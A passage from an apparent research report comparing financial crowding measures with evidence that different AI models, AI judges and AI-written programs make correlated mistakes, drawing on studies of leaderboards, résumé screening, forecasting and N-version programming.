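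*Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025) infers crowding from how quickly a strategy's returns decay. Its model fits momentum strategies but not value strategies, perhaps because investors disagree about which shares are cheap and so do not all buy the same ones.

### The absorption ratio

Mark Kritzman and three co-authors introduced the absorption ratio in 2010 to measure how closely a whole market is tied together. *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics*, by Bisias, Flood and colleagues, describes it as the share of the variance in a set of returns that a fixed number of common factors explain. A statistical method called principal components analysis extracts these factors from the returns, so unlike the factors in comomentum, they have no names or economic meaning chosen in advance.

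The first principal component is the weighted mix of assets that varies the most. The second is the mix that varies the most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If λ₁ is the variance of the first component, λ₂ that of the second, and there are N assets, the absorption ratio for the first n components is

AR = (λ₁ + … + λ_n) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N)

In the simple case where all N assets have variance σ² and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the first component is just the average of all the assets. Its λ₁ is σ²[1 + (N−1)ρ], and the total variance is Nσ². With one component, then,

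AR = [1 + (N−1)ρ] / N = 1 / N_eff

So the absorption ratio is the reciprocal of the effective number. For ten assets with ρ = 0.4, one component explains 46% of the variance. *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages* (Apps, 2020) found that one component explained 70 to 80% of the variance in returns for ten European banks and insurers. If the companies were all equally volatile and equally correlated, they would be equivalent to only 1.25 to 1.4 independent companies.

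The ratio can be calculated for almost anything with public prices, using only those prices. Kritzman and his co-authors used it on industries in the US stock market and on US house prices.

However, the absorption ratio includes the movements that Lou and Polk remove. In the example with the volatile market, the ratio for a large group of shares would rise from about 55% to about 70%, while comomentum would not change. A high ratio indicates that spreading money across these assets will not reduce risk much, but it is weak evidence that investors have crowded into them.

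The level of the absorption ratio can also mislead. The top ten of 50 components always absorb at least 20% of the variance, even when the assets are independent, so a ratio of 30% might be unremarkable. Changes in the ratio over time are usually more informative.

### Composite scores

Because each measure is incomplete, some data companies combine several. *MSCI Integrated Factor Crowding Model* (Bonne, Roisenberg and colleagues, 2018) scores whole strategies, such as momentum or value, by comparing the fifth of shares that each strategy favours most with the fifth it favours least.

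| Component | Calculation | Why a high value may indicate crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation spread | How expensive the favoured shares are relative to the others | Investors have bid up the favoured shares |
| Short interest spread | Shares sold short as a fraction of those available to borrow, least favoured minus most favoured | Hedge funds may be betting on the strategy |
| Pairwise correlation | Much like comomentum, but with 63 daily returns | Investors are trading the same shares together |
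| Relative volatility | Expected volatility of the strategy divided by that of the market | Money is moving in and out in large amounts |
| Past return | The strategy's return over three years | Investors have chased good performance |

One part of the valuation spread is ln(b₅/b₁), where b₁ and b₅ are the median book-to-price ratios of the most and least favoured shares. If b₁ is 0.2 and b₅ is 0.5, this part equals 0.92. If the most favoured shares then rise 25% in price and nothing else changes, b₁ falls to 0.16 and this part rises to 1.14.

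The five components come in different units, so Bonne and colleagues convert each into a standardised score by subtracting its past average and dividing by a standard deviation. The final score is a weighted average of the five, and a score above 1 puts a strategy in roughly the top 7% of their observations. Since they measure crowding against each strategy's own past, a strategy that has been equally crowded throughout the data will look normal.

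MSCI also scores individual companies. In MSCI's *Can Crowding Scores Quantify US Stocks’ Fragility?* (2024), Nvidia, Meta and Broadcom were the most crowded of the ten largest US companies on 24 April 2024. Those ten companies made up 28% of MSCI's broad US index, the highest share in 30 years. Microsoft was about average and Apple was relatively uncrowded, so a company can be very large without its shares being a crowded trade.

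MSCI measures the index's concentration with an "effective number of stocks", 1/Σw², where w is each company's weight. The index had 2,375 companies and an effective number of 81. This formula ignores correlation, so it doesn't measure the effective number of independent systems. Ten equally weighted companies whose share prices always move together have an effective number of 10 by MSCI's formula and 1 by the formula that uses ρ.

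A composite crowding score can be hard to distinguish from the measures that go into it. The company scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with momentum in the US, and MSCI's *Crowd Control, Momentum and Concentrated Markets* identifies momentum as the strongest influence on the returns of crowded shares relative to uncrowded ones. A share that has risen because the company's profits doubled may therefore look crowded. When MSCI adjusted the scores for momentum, value and similar traits, Nvidia looked less crowded and Alphabet and Amazon looked much more crowded. As with comomentum, the result depends on which traits the analyst adjusts for before measuring crowding.

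### Cases where the measures disagree

Each of the four hypothetical situations below would worry an investor who used one measure of crowding but go unnoticed by an investor who used another.

| Situation | Overlap in filings | Days-ADV | Absorption ratio | Comomentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds own the same large companies and rarely trade | High | Usually low | Little effect | Little effect |
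| Funds own different oil companies while the oil price swings | Low | Usually low | High for oil shares | Little effect |
| A hundred funds share one holding in a small company | Low | High for that company | Little effect | Little effect |
| Momentum funds have shorted the same shares and rush to buy them back | No data | No data | Somewhat higher | Higher |

The pension funds are the least dangerous, even though their portfolios overlap the most, because they do not borrow and nothing forces them to sell. The momentum funds are the most dangerous, and Form 13F would not show their short positions. An investor who wanted to see quant funds building up bets against the same companies before the summer of 2025 would have had to look at short interest, which is available more often and with less delay than the quarterly filings.

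## Did crowding measures warn of crashes?

A crowded strategy can earn poor returns for years without crashing. Studies that follow strategies over time mostly find that returns were lower after crowding measures were high. They disagree about whether high readings also preceded crashes, partly because they measure crowding differently and partly because there have been few crashes to study.

### Returns after crowding

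Lou and Polk sorted 564 months from 1965 to 2011 into five groups by comomentum, after removing the part that recent market returns and volatility could explain. They then tracked a momentum portfolio formed in each month.

| Comomentum | Average monthly return, year 1 | Average monthly return, year 2 | Days with a loss above 1%, first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.88% | 0.24% | 8.4% |
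| Second | 0.68% | −0.22% | 7.9% |
| Middle | 0.71% | −0.43% | 10.1% |
| Fourth | 0.67% | −0.90% | 14.1% |
| Highest fifth | −0.18% | −0.84% | 22.5% |

In the two years after comomentum was highest, momentum earned 1.07 percentage points a month less than in the two years after it was lowest, or more than 25 points less in total. Lou and Polk attribute the gap to crowded buying, which had pushed prices too far before they fell back.

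Their further tests support this explanation. Institutions held less than 5% of US shares for most of the period from 1927 to 1964, and in those years comomentum predicted nothing. After 1980, the gap was 1.42 points a month among shares with high institutional ownership, compared with 0.54 among the rest. The result also held without hindsight, with a gap of 1.24 points when they ranked comomentum within ten-year windows.

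Kang, Rouwenhorst and Tang (2020), in *Crowding and Factor Returns*, found a similar pattern in commodity futures, where a US regulator publishes traders' total positions every week. They measured crowding in each of 26 commodities by how far speculators' net holdings exceeded their average over the previous year. From 1993 to 2019, momentum portfolios earned an average of 2.51% over the 13 weeks after a less crowded week and roughly nothing after a more crowded one. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding lowered returns by about 8% a year, roughly the strategy's average return.

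MSCI found a smaller effect in its own test. Crowded shares lagged uncrowded ones by about 1.5% a year from January 1995 to April 2024, after adjustment for traits such as momentum. In the US, however, crowded shares had been ahead since the second half of 2022. MSCI sells the crowding score it tested, so an independent test would be more convincing.

None of these results requires a crash. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's *Whales or minnows?* describes a more ordinary way for crowding to reduce profits. Managers who trade the same shares on the same day move the price against each other, so they all pay more to trade. Bouchaud, who chairs Capital Fund Management, thinks additional momentum investors may even strengthen the trends they follow, up to a point, while these trading costs use up the profit.

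Chincarini and colleagues' results appear to contradict the other studies. From 1980 to 2021, the fifth of shares with the highest days-ADV earned 0.54% a month more than three standard factors would explain, and the fifth with the lowest earned 0.90% a month less. But they compared different shares at the same time, whereas Lou and Polk compared one strategy at different times. Institutions may hold a lot of a share because they have correctly judged it cheap, even if a strategy that many of them follow has become less profitable. Chincarini and colleagues interpret the higher return as compensation for the risk of being unable to sell.

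### Crashes after crowding

In Lou and Polk's data, days on which momentum lost more than 1% were more than twice as common after the highest comomentum as after the lowest. Lou and Polk also report that returns became more negatively skewed, meaning that the extreme losses were larger relative to the extreme gains. The skew is better evidence of crash risk, because bad days would also become more common if returns varied more in both directions.

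Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, reached the opposite conclusion using institutions' quarterly filings from 1980 to 2015. They counted an institution as a momentum investor if its trades had favoured recent winners in each of the last four quarters. They measured crowding by the number of these investors, the money they managed and the amount they traded.

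More crowding predicted lower average returns, as in the other studies of momentum. It also went with a higher chance of a very bad quarter in 22 of 24 estimates, although only four of these were statistically significant. The chance of a very good quarter fell by a similar amount, so crowding seemed to shift the whole range of returns downwards without making the worst losses disproportionately likely.

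By some measures, momentum was safer when it was crowded. Its annual volatility was 32% after the third of quarters with the fewest momentum investors and 17% after the third with the most. Barroso and colleagues made 36 comparisons of volatility, skewness and the frequency of extreme returns. Nine showed significantly less risk after crowding and one showed significantly more. Eight of the nine used the number of momentum investors, while measures based on their money or trading showed almost no effect. The evidence that crowding reduces risk is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it lowers returns.

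*Not All Factors Crowd Equally* found that crowding measures warned of crashes for some strategies but not others. It set its thresholds using data from 1980 to 2000 and tested them on data from 2001 to 2024. It counted a month as a crash if the return was as bad as the worst tenth of monthly returns in the earlier period.

| Strategy | Crash months when crowded | Crash months when uncrowded | p-value |
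|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term reversal | 16.9% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
| Long-term reversal | 19.4% | 11.8% | 0.10 |
| Holding the whole market | 15.0% | 8.9% | 0.22 |
| Momentum | 10.9% | 28.2% | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if crowding had no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the momentum result is significant. The higher crash rates for the reversal strategies are not well established, but they are plausible because these strategies buy recent losers, much like the contrarian strategy that lost heavily in August 2007.

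The paper presents its momentum result as support for Barroso and colleagues, but that reading depends on how it defines crowding. It does not use data on who holds what. It classifies a strategy as crowded when its risk-adjusted returns over the past three years are low relative to a fitted curve, so "uncrowded" momentum is momentum that has recently done well. Lou and Polk, Barroso and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all found that good returns attract more investors. Many of the months this paper labels uncrowded may therefore have been crowded by the other measures, in which case the 28.2% crash rate would support Lou and Polk instead.

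Chincarini and colleagues studied individual shares and found that a high days-ADV predicted more negatively skewed weekly returns over the following year. They removed market and industry movements from the returns, so the finding concerns crashes at single companies. The effect was significant from 1993 to 2021 but not from 1980 to 1992.

*Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) measured crowding among hedge funds only. It used the filings of 1,466 managers from 2004 to 2016, according to *Study finds ‘significant’ crowding in hedge funds*. In a summary of the research, the three researchers report that shares more exposed to crowding fell further during market distress, and that this exposure helps explain why some funds lost more than others.

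Brown and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Barroso and colleagues, because crowding may make losses worse once a market is in distress without making distress more likely. Barroso and colleagues' result also doesn't contradict the usual explanation of August 2007, because they deliberately left borrowing and margin calls out of their analysis.

### Investors who hold back

Barroso and colleagues also built a model to explain why crowding need not cause crashes. Informed investors receive news that will eventually move a price by δ. Momentum investors do not see the news, but they buy when the price starts to move, hoping it will move further. They cannot tell how much of the move came from informed investors and how much from other momentum investors.

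Suppose they ignore this problem and always assume that the two groups together have two-thirds of the money in the market, which is the average. They will then expect the final move to be 1.5 times what they have seen so far. Solving for the price at which purchases equal sales gives

f / δ = k_I / (1 − 1.5 k_M)

where f is the price move before the news becomes public, and k_I and k_M are the fractions of money that belong to informed and momentum investors. With k_I at 30%, the results are:

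| Money with momentum investors | Price move as a share of what the news justifies |
|---|---|
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 120% |
| 60% | 300% |

At 40%, the price stops short of its proper level and momentum investors make money. At 60%, these investors have mostly been reacting to each other, and the price collapses when the news comes out.

More careful investors would realise that a very large move probably comes from a crowd, and would buy proportionately less as the move grew. When Barroso and colleagues simulated 100,000 markets with such investors, the crashes disappeared, even though nobody could observe the size of the crowd. A cruder rule, in which investors expected the final move to be 1.12 times the move they had seen, instead of 1.5 times, also prevented extreme losses. But investors who followed it earned a risk-adjusted gain about 70% smaller than that of the careful investors.

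Real institutions seem to limit their momentum investing somewhat. On five of the six crowding measures, momentum investing declined after the strategy had been volatile. It also seems to have declined before the momentum crash of 2009. Some of these investors may have been reacting only to volatility rather than to crowding.

In Lou and Polk's model, momentum traders don't cut back enough to offset the effect of a larger crowd, even when they know exactly how much money is following the strategy.

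### Reasons the results differ

Measures based on returns may pick up something other than crowding. Barroso and colleagues examined the momentum gap, the difference in past returns between winners and losers, which some researchers use as a sign of crowding. They sorted quarters into three equal groups by the size of the gap. Momentum's volatility was 39% after the quarters with the largest gaps and 13% after those with the smallest. These figures hardly changed when they removed the part of the gap related to institutional holdings, so the gap probably predicts risk for some reason other than crowding. They did not run this test on comomentum, which may have the same problem.

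Holdings data are incomplete because filings omit short positions and borrowing. The method of identifying momentum investors is also noisy. An institution that ignored past returns would have about a 6% chance of qualifying by luck, and only 10% of institutions qualified. This noise makes any real link with crashes harder to detect, though the link with average returns was still detectable.

Quarterly filings are also too infrequent to capture a sell-off that lasts only days. In the weekly commodity data, the measure based on positions clearly predicted returns, but Kang and colleagues' version of comomentum did not. They suggest that 26 commodities may be too few for a correlation measure to work well. However, they tested average returns, not crashes, so their study cannot settle the disagreement about momentum.

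Crashes are rare, and no method can do much about that. Barroso and colleagues had 138 quarters of momentum returns, so the worst 5% is about seven quarters. With so few cases, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and a single episode such as 2009 can strongly influence the result.

Finally, a useful crowding measure could have a poor forecasting record because investors act on it. If enough of them leave a crowded trade gradually in response to a high reading, the crash may never happen and the warning will look like a false alarm.

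### Before the losses of 2025 and 2026

The companies that calculate crowding scores sell them, and there is little public evidence of what the scores showed just before the recent losses. In April 2024, MSCI rated semiconductors among the most crowded US industries. That was two and a half years before the October 2026 sell-off in AI shares, too early to help an investor decide when to sell.

Goldman Sachs's records of its clients' trades had a similar problem. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* reports that hedge funds had been adding to a group of about 100 AI-related shares since early 2025 and began selling on 8 October 2026, a week before the worst day. Stock-picking funds were still up 14.3% for 2026 after the bad week, so a fund that left when the trade first became popular could have missed most of that gain. The October selling was more timely evidence, but by then funds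 were already leaving.

Most of the public discussion of crowding came after the losses. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) appeared in November, and MSCI also published its account of the summer 2025 losses after they occurred. Both explanations may be right, but neither shows that anyone could have predicted the losses.

### Would companies that use AI hold back?

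Applied to AI systems, these measures of similarity could at best show how many systems are likely to fail if a shared flaw is exposed. They are unlikely to predict when that will happen, because the timing depends on other things, such as a supplier changing the layout of its credit notes.

The careful investors in Barroso and colleagues' model hold back because a crowd costs them money and they can infer its size from the price. A company choosing software to read its invoices has neither reason to avoid a popular AI model. Competitors' use of the same model does not make it less accurate on the company's invoices and need not raise its fee. A popular model may even be more attractive, since staff already know how to use it and other software works with it. Other people would also bear much of the additional harm from systems failing together, so the company has little incentive to pay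 more for a less common model.

Some exceptions occur where AI systems compete for something scarce. Trading firms whose agents share a model would see their profits shrink as they bid for the same shares. Employers that rank applicants with the same model would make offers to the same people, and more of those offers would be declined. These firms might well look for a different model even if nobody measured how similar their systems were.

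The finding that crowded momentum was no more prone to crashes provides little reassurance for most other uses, because it may depend on investors having noticed the crowd and held back. Lou and Polk's more worrying results do not carry over directly either, because they depend on investors moving prices that they all share.

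## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

On almost every test researchers have tried, models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. Error correlations range from below 0.1 to about 0.9, depending heavily on the test and the models. A company that switches to a less popular model may therefore gain less protection from shared mistakes than it expects.

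### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. They compared every pair of models on two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score on a common test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs one leaderboard, and Stanford University runs the other, called Helm.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
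| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | Mostly 10 | 4 |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice predicts | 100% | 97.5% |

Two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because exam writers pick wrong options that will tempt people. The measure also shows only how similar two models' answers are when both fail, while error correlation depends on how often both fail.

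Some agreement may be unrelated to the content of the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement among hundreds of models.

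Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair contributed to its agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where many developers keep their architectures secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. For two models with different developers (and, on Hugging Face, different architectures), the regression estimates imply these rates of agreement:

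| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |
| One below average, one above | 38% | 58% |
| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |

On Helm, agreement between models rises steadily with their accuracy. The effect is much smaller on Hugging Face, where two weak models agree about as often as two average ones.

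### Why accurate models might err alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Error correlation treats two models as alike when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it takes account of how sure each model is:

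CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability, over all the questions, that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this probability is Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o.

The expected agreement, c_exp, describes two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones. If every question has K options,

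c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on right answers. The second covers agreement on wrong ones, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If they give the same answer to 85% of the questions, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.57. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of questions even if their mistakes were independent, so 90% agreement would give them a CAPA of about 0.

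Goel and colleagues split 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

CAPA could exaggerate the trend because its scores depend partly on how confident the models are. On two-option questions, two identical copies of a model that always gives each option 50% would score 0. Stronger models tend to be more confident in their answers, which could make them look more alike. However, Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so this effect cannot fully explain the trend.

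The newest models to show the pattern are AI judges, which evaluate other models' output. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were right 66% of the time and had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a leading commercial judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

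Wrong reference labels could produce part of this pattern. Each leading judge made only about 32 errors. If 12 of the 400 pairs had the wrong label, accurate judges would all appear to fail on those 12. Even if their other mistakes were independent, their error correlation would be about 0.36. The same 12 pairs would give the open-weight judges a correlation of only about 0.06, because they make so many other mistakes. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found almost no change in the correlation, but they ran this check on the open-weight judges, whose correlation is the least sensitive to wrong labels.

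Wrong labels are less likely to explain the results of a second test, on the safety of responses. The same three leading judges were right only 71% of the time in this test, yet their correlation was 0.60. The open-weight judges were nearly as accurate, at 65%, but their correlation was 0.29. The leading judges may share a view of safety that differs from the human labellers' view, which would count as shared error even if the judges were right.

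*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite relationship with accuracy. The models that did worst on its 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, while the two that did best, from the Claude and Gemini families, had a correlation of 0.12. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard results because it covers so few tasks and only one pair of strong models, but it suggests that accurate models do not have to fail together.

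### Measurements on newer models

Several other studies from 2026 measured error correlation on different kinds of task.

Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and smaller groups of them on programming and science. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used true-or-false claims. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

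| Study | Models | Task | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | Estimating quantities | 0.59 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better response | 0.56 |
| Chen | 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mathematics | 0.53 |
| Kohli | Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 |
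| Chen | 18 models | Programming | 0.27 |
| Chen | 52 models, without some of the newest | Multiple-choice science | 0.25 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | True-or-false claims | 0.25 |

The ranking partly reflects the choice of questions. Kohli, for example, deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Some of the models' shared errors are therefore readings that a large minority of people would accept. But the nine models had an effective number of 2.2, compared with Kohli's figure of 5.8 for human annotators, so the ambiguity of the items cannot explain all of the models' agreement.

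Using models from different developers lowered the correlation slightly in some of these studies. In Chen's comparison of 15 models, the correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. For Hossain and colleagues' leading judges, the correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference.

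Gorbett and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, when they tried to read each model's judgement from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim) instead of from its answer. Overall, errors in these internal readings were at least as correlated as errors in the written answers, so the models' similarity probably doesn't come only from how they phrase their replies.

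Two studies found that some pairs of models make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 science questions that both got wrong, when chance predicted about 5. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, at 10 out of 14, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess over chance was not statistically significant. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts on all three sets of facts tested.

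### Judges that share the mistakes they mark

An AI judge without an answer key is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to questions from a test with 8,707 suitable items. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

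The correlation between the marks a judge gave models and their CAPA similarity to that judge averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Much of this correlation arises because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble the judges more. After adjustment for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the judge's own developer. It made more accurate models look worse, because the judge marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

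### Applicants that every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job advertisements. The researchers rated 450 of these résumé and job pairs by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of two typical models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65.

They then simulated groups of firms filling the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If every firm used the same model, they would all pick the same people and reject the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere.

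Some of those rejections were correct. The résumés came in equal numbers from three fields, so two-thirds of the applicants for any given job came from outside its field, and many of them may have been unsuitable. The 20% figure measures how strongly the firms' decisions coincided, but not how many good applicants they overlooked.

A second simulation let each firm hire one person and make another offer if its first choice declined. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory of monoculture predicts. The firms hired the best-qualified people when they used the latest models from different developers. These models made more similar decisions than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this similarity.

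### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

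All of the events had happened before the test, so the models might have read about them in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77. This check can miss a question if only one or two of the models had learned the outcome.

A more serious problem is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two models make unrelated guesses that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both forecasts will usually be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, even though the guesses are unrelated. The three real models had some skill, so this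 calculation does not fit them exactly, but it shows that a correlation near 0.8 is weak evidence of shared reasoning. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

Spiro's second study tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the true outcomes. After adjustment for the outcomes, the crowd had closed an estimated 2.3% of its gap with the models (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

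The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it does not rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People who know less about a subject might rely on the models more.

Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd's errors already correlated with the models' errors across five subject areas, at 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five data points are too few to draw a confident conclusion.

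### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no right answer, so models can share a decision tendency without making a mistake. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared them using cosine similarity, the measure Chincarini and colleagues used for overlap between institutions' holdings. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

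*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, which makes these averages less striking than they look. Counting ideas directly is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had studied, the share was 90.2%.

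Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The models clearly favour the same metaphor, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. The models may not favour it more than people do, and neither study has a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

### Test questions and deployed agents

All of these studies gave every model the same fixed requests, and none measured agents at work. A deployed agent has its owner's instructions, documents and tools, which can change the mistakes it makes. An agent that reads invoices, for example, might use a calculator or ask a person about an unusual amount, and so avoid an error that its underlying model shares with others. Even rewording a request can change the answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in ways that encouraged originality, the most common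 idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%.

Other features of deployment could make failures more alike. Agents in the same market often read the same news, and when an agent takes many steps, an early misreading can affect the later ones. Researchers who study AI-written code have examined longer tasks, but still under controlled conditions.

Error correlation also depends on the mix of cases. Test designers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, whereas most invoices are routine. Two invoice products built on rival models could therefore have an error correlation well above or below 0.5.

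## How much agreement is more than one should expect?

Two systems' errors can be positively correlated without a shared flaw, because some invoices, such as smudged scans, are hard for any reader. Anyone who claims that two systems agree too much therefore needs a null model, which is an assumption about how much they would agree if they were independent. Researchers using different null models have reached nearly opposite conclusions about similar AI systems.

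### Hard cases and joint failure

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs, such as those for flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write versions that would vote. The plan relied on the versions failing independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a report for NASA, showed that independent failure is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

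Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If the teams work separately, two versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two versions' overall failure rates. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

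Suppose θ is 0.01 for half of the inputs and 0.19 for the other half. Each version fails 10% of the time on average, so multiplying two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure probability of 0.01. The true probability is (0.0001 + 0.0361)/2 = 0.0181, which is 81% higher. The error correlation is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. In this example, it is 0.0081/0.09 = 0.09.

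Joint failures can be a problem even when all failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that failed on one input in 5,000 on average. On about 99% of inputs, no program failed, and on the rest, at most a tenth of the programs did. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs were harder than others, reaching that level of reliability would take 17 programs.

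The same thing may be happening with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 AI-written versions of one program. They found 429 test cases on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. But they traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

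θ(x) measures how many versions fail on an input, but not why. An input may be hard for anyone, or it may be hard only because all the programmers learned the same wrong formula. The probability of a joint failure is the same in both cases, although only the wrong formula is a flaw that different programmers might have avoided.

### Different methods have different hard cases

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to versions built by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

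P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Suppose, as before, that method A fails on 1% of one half of the inputs and 19% of the other half, which is 10% overall. In each row below, method B also fails on 10% of the inputs overall.

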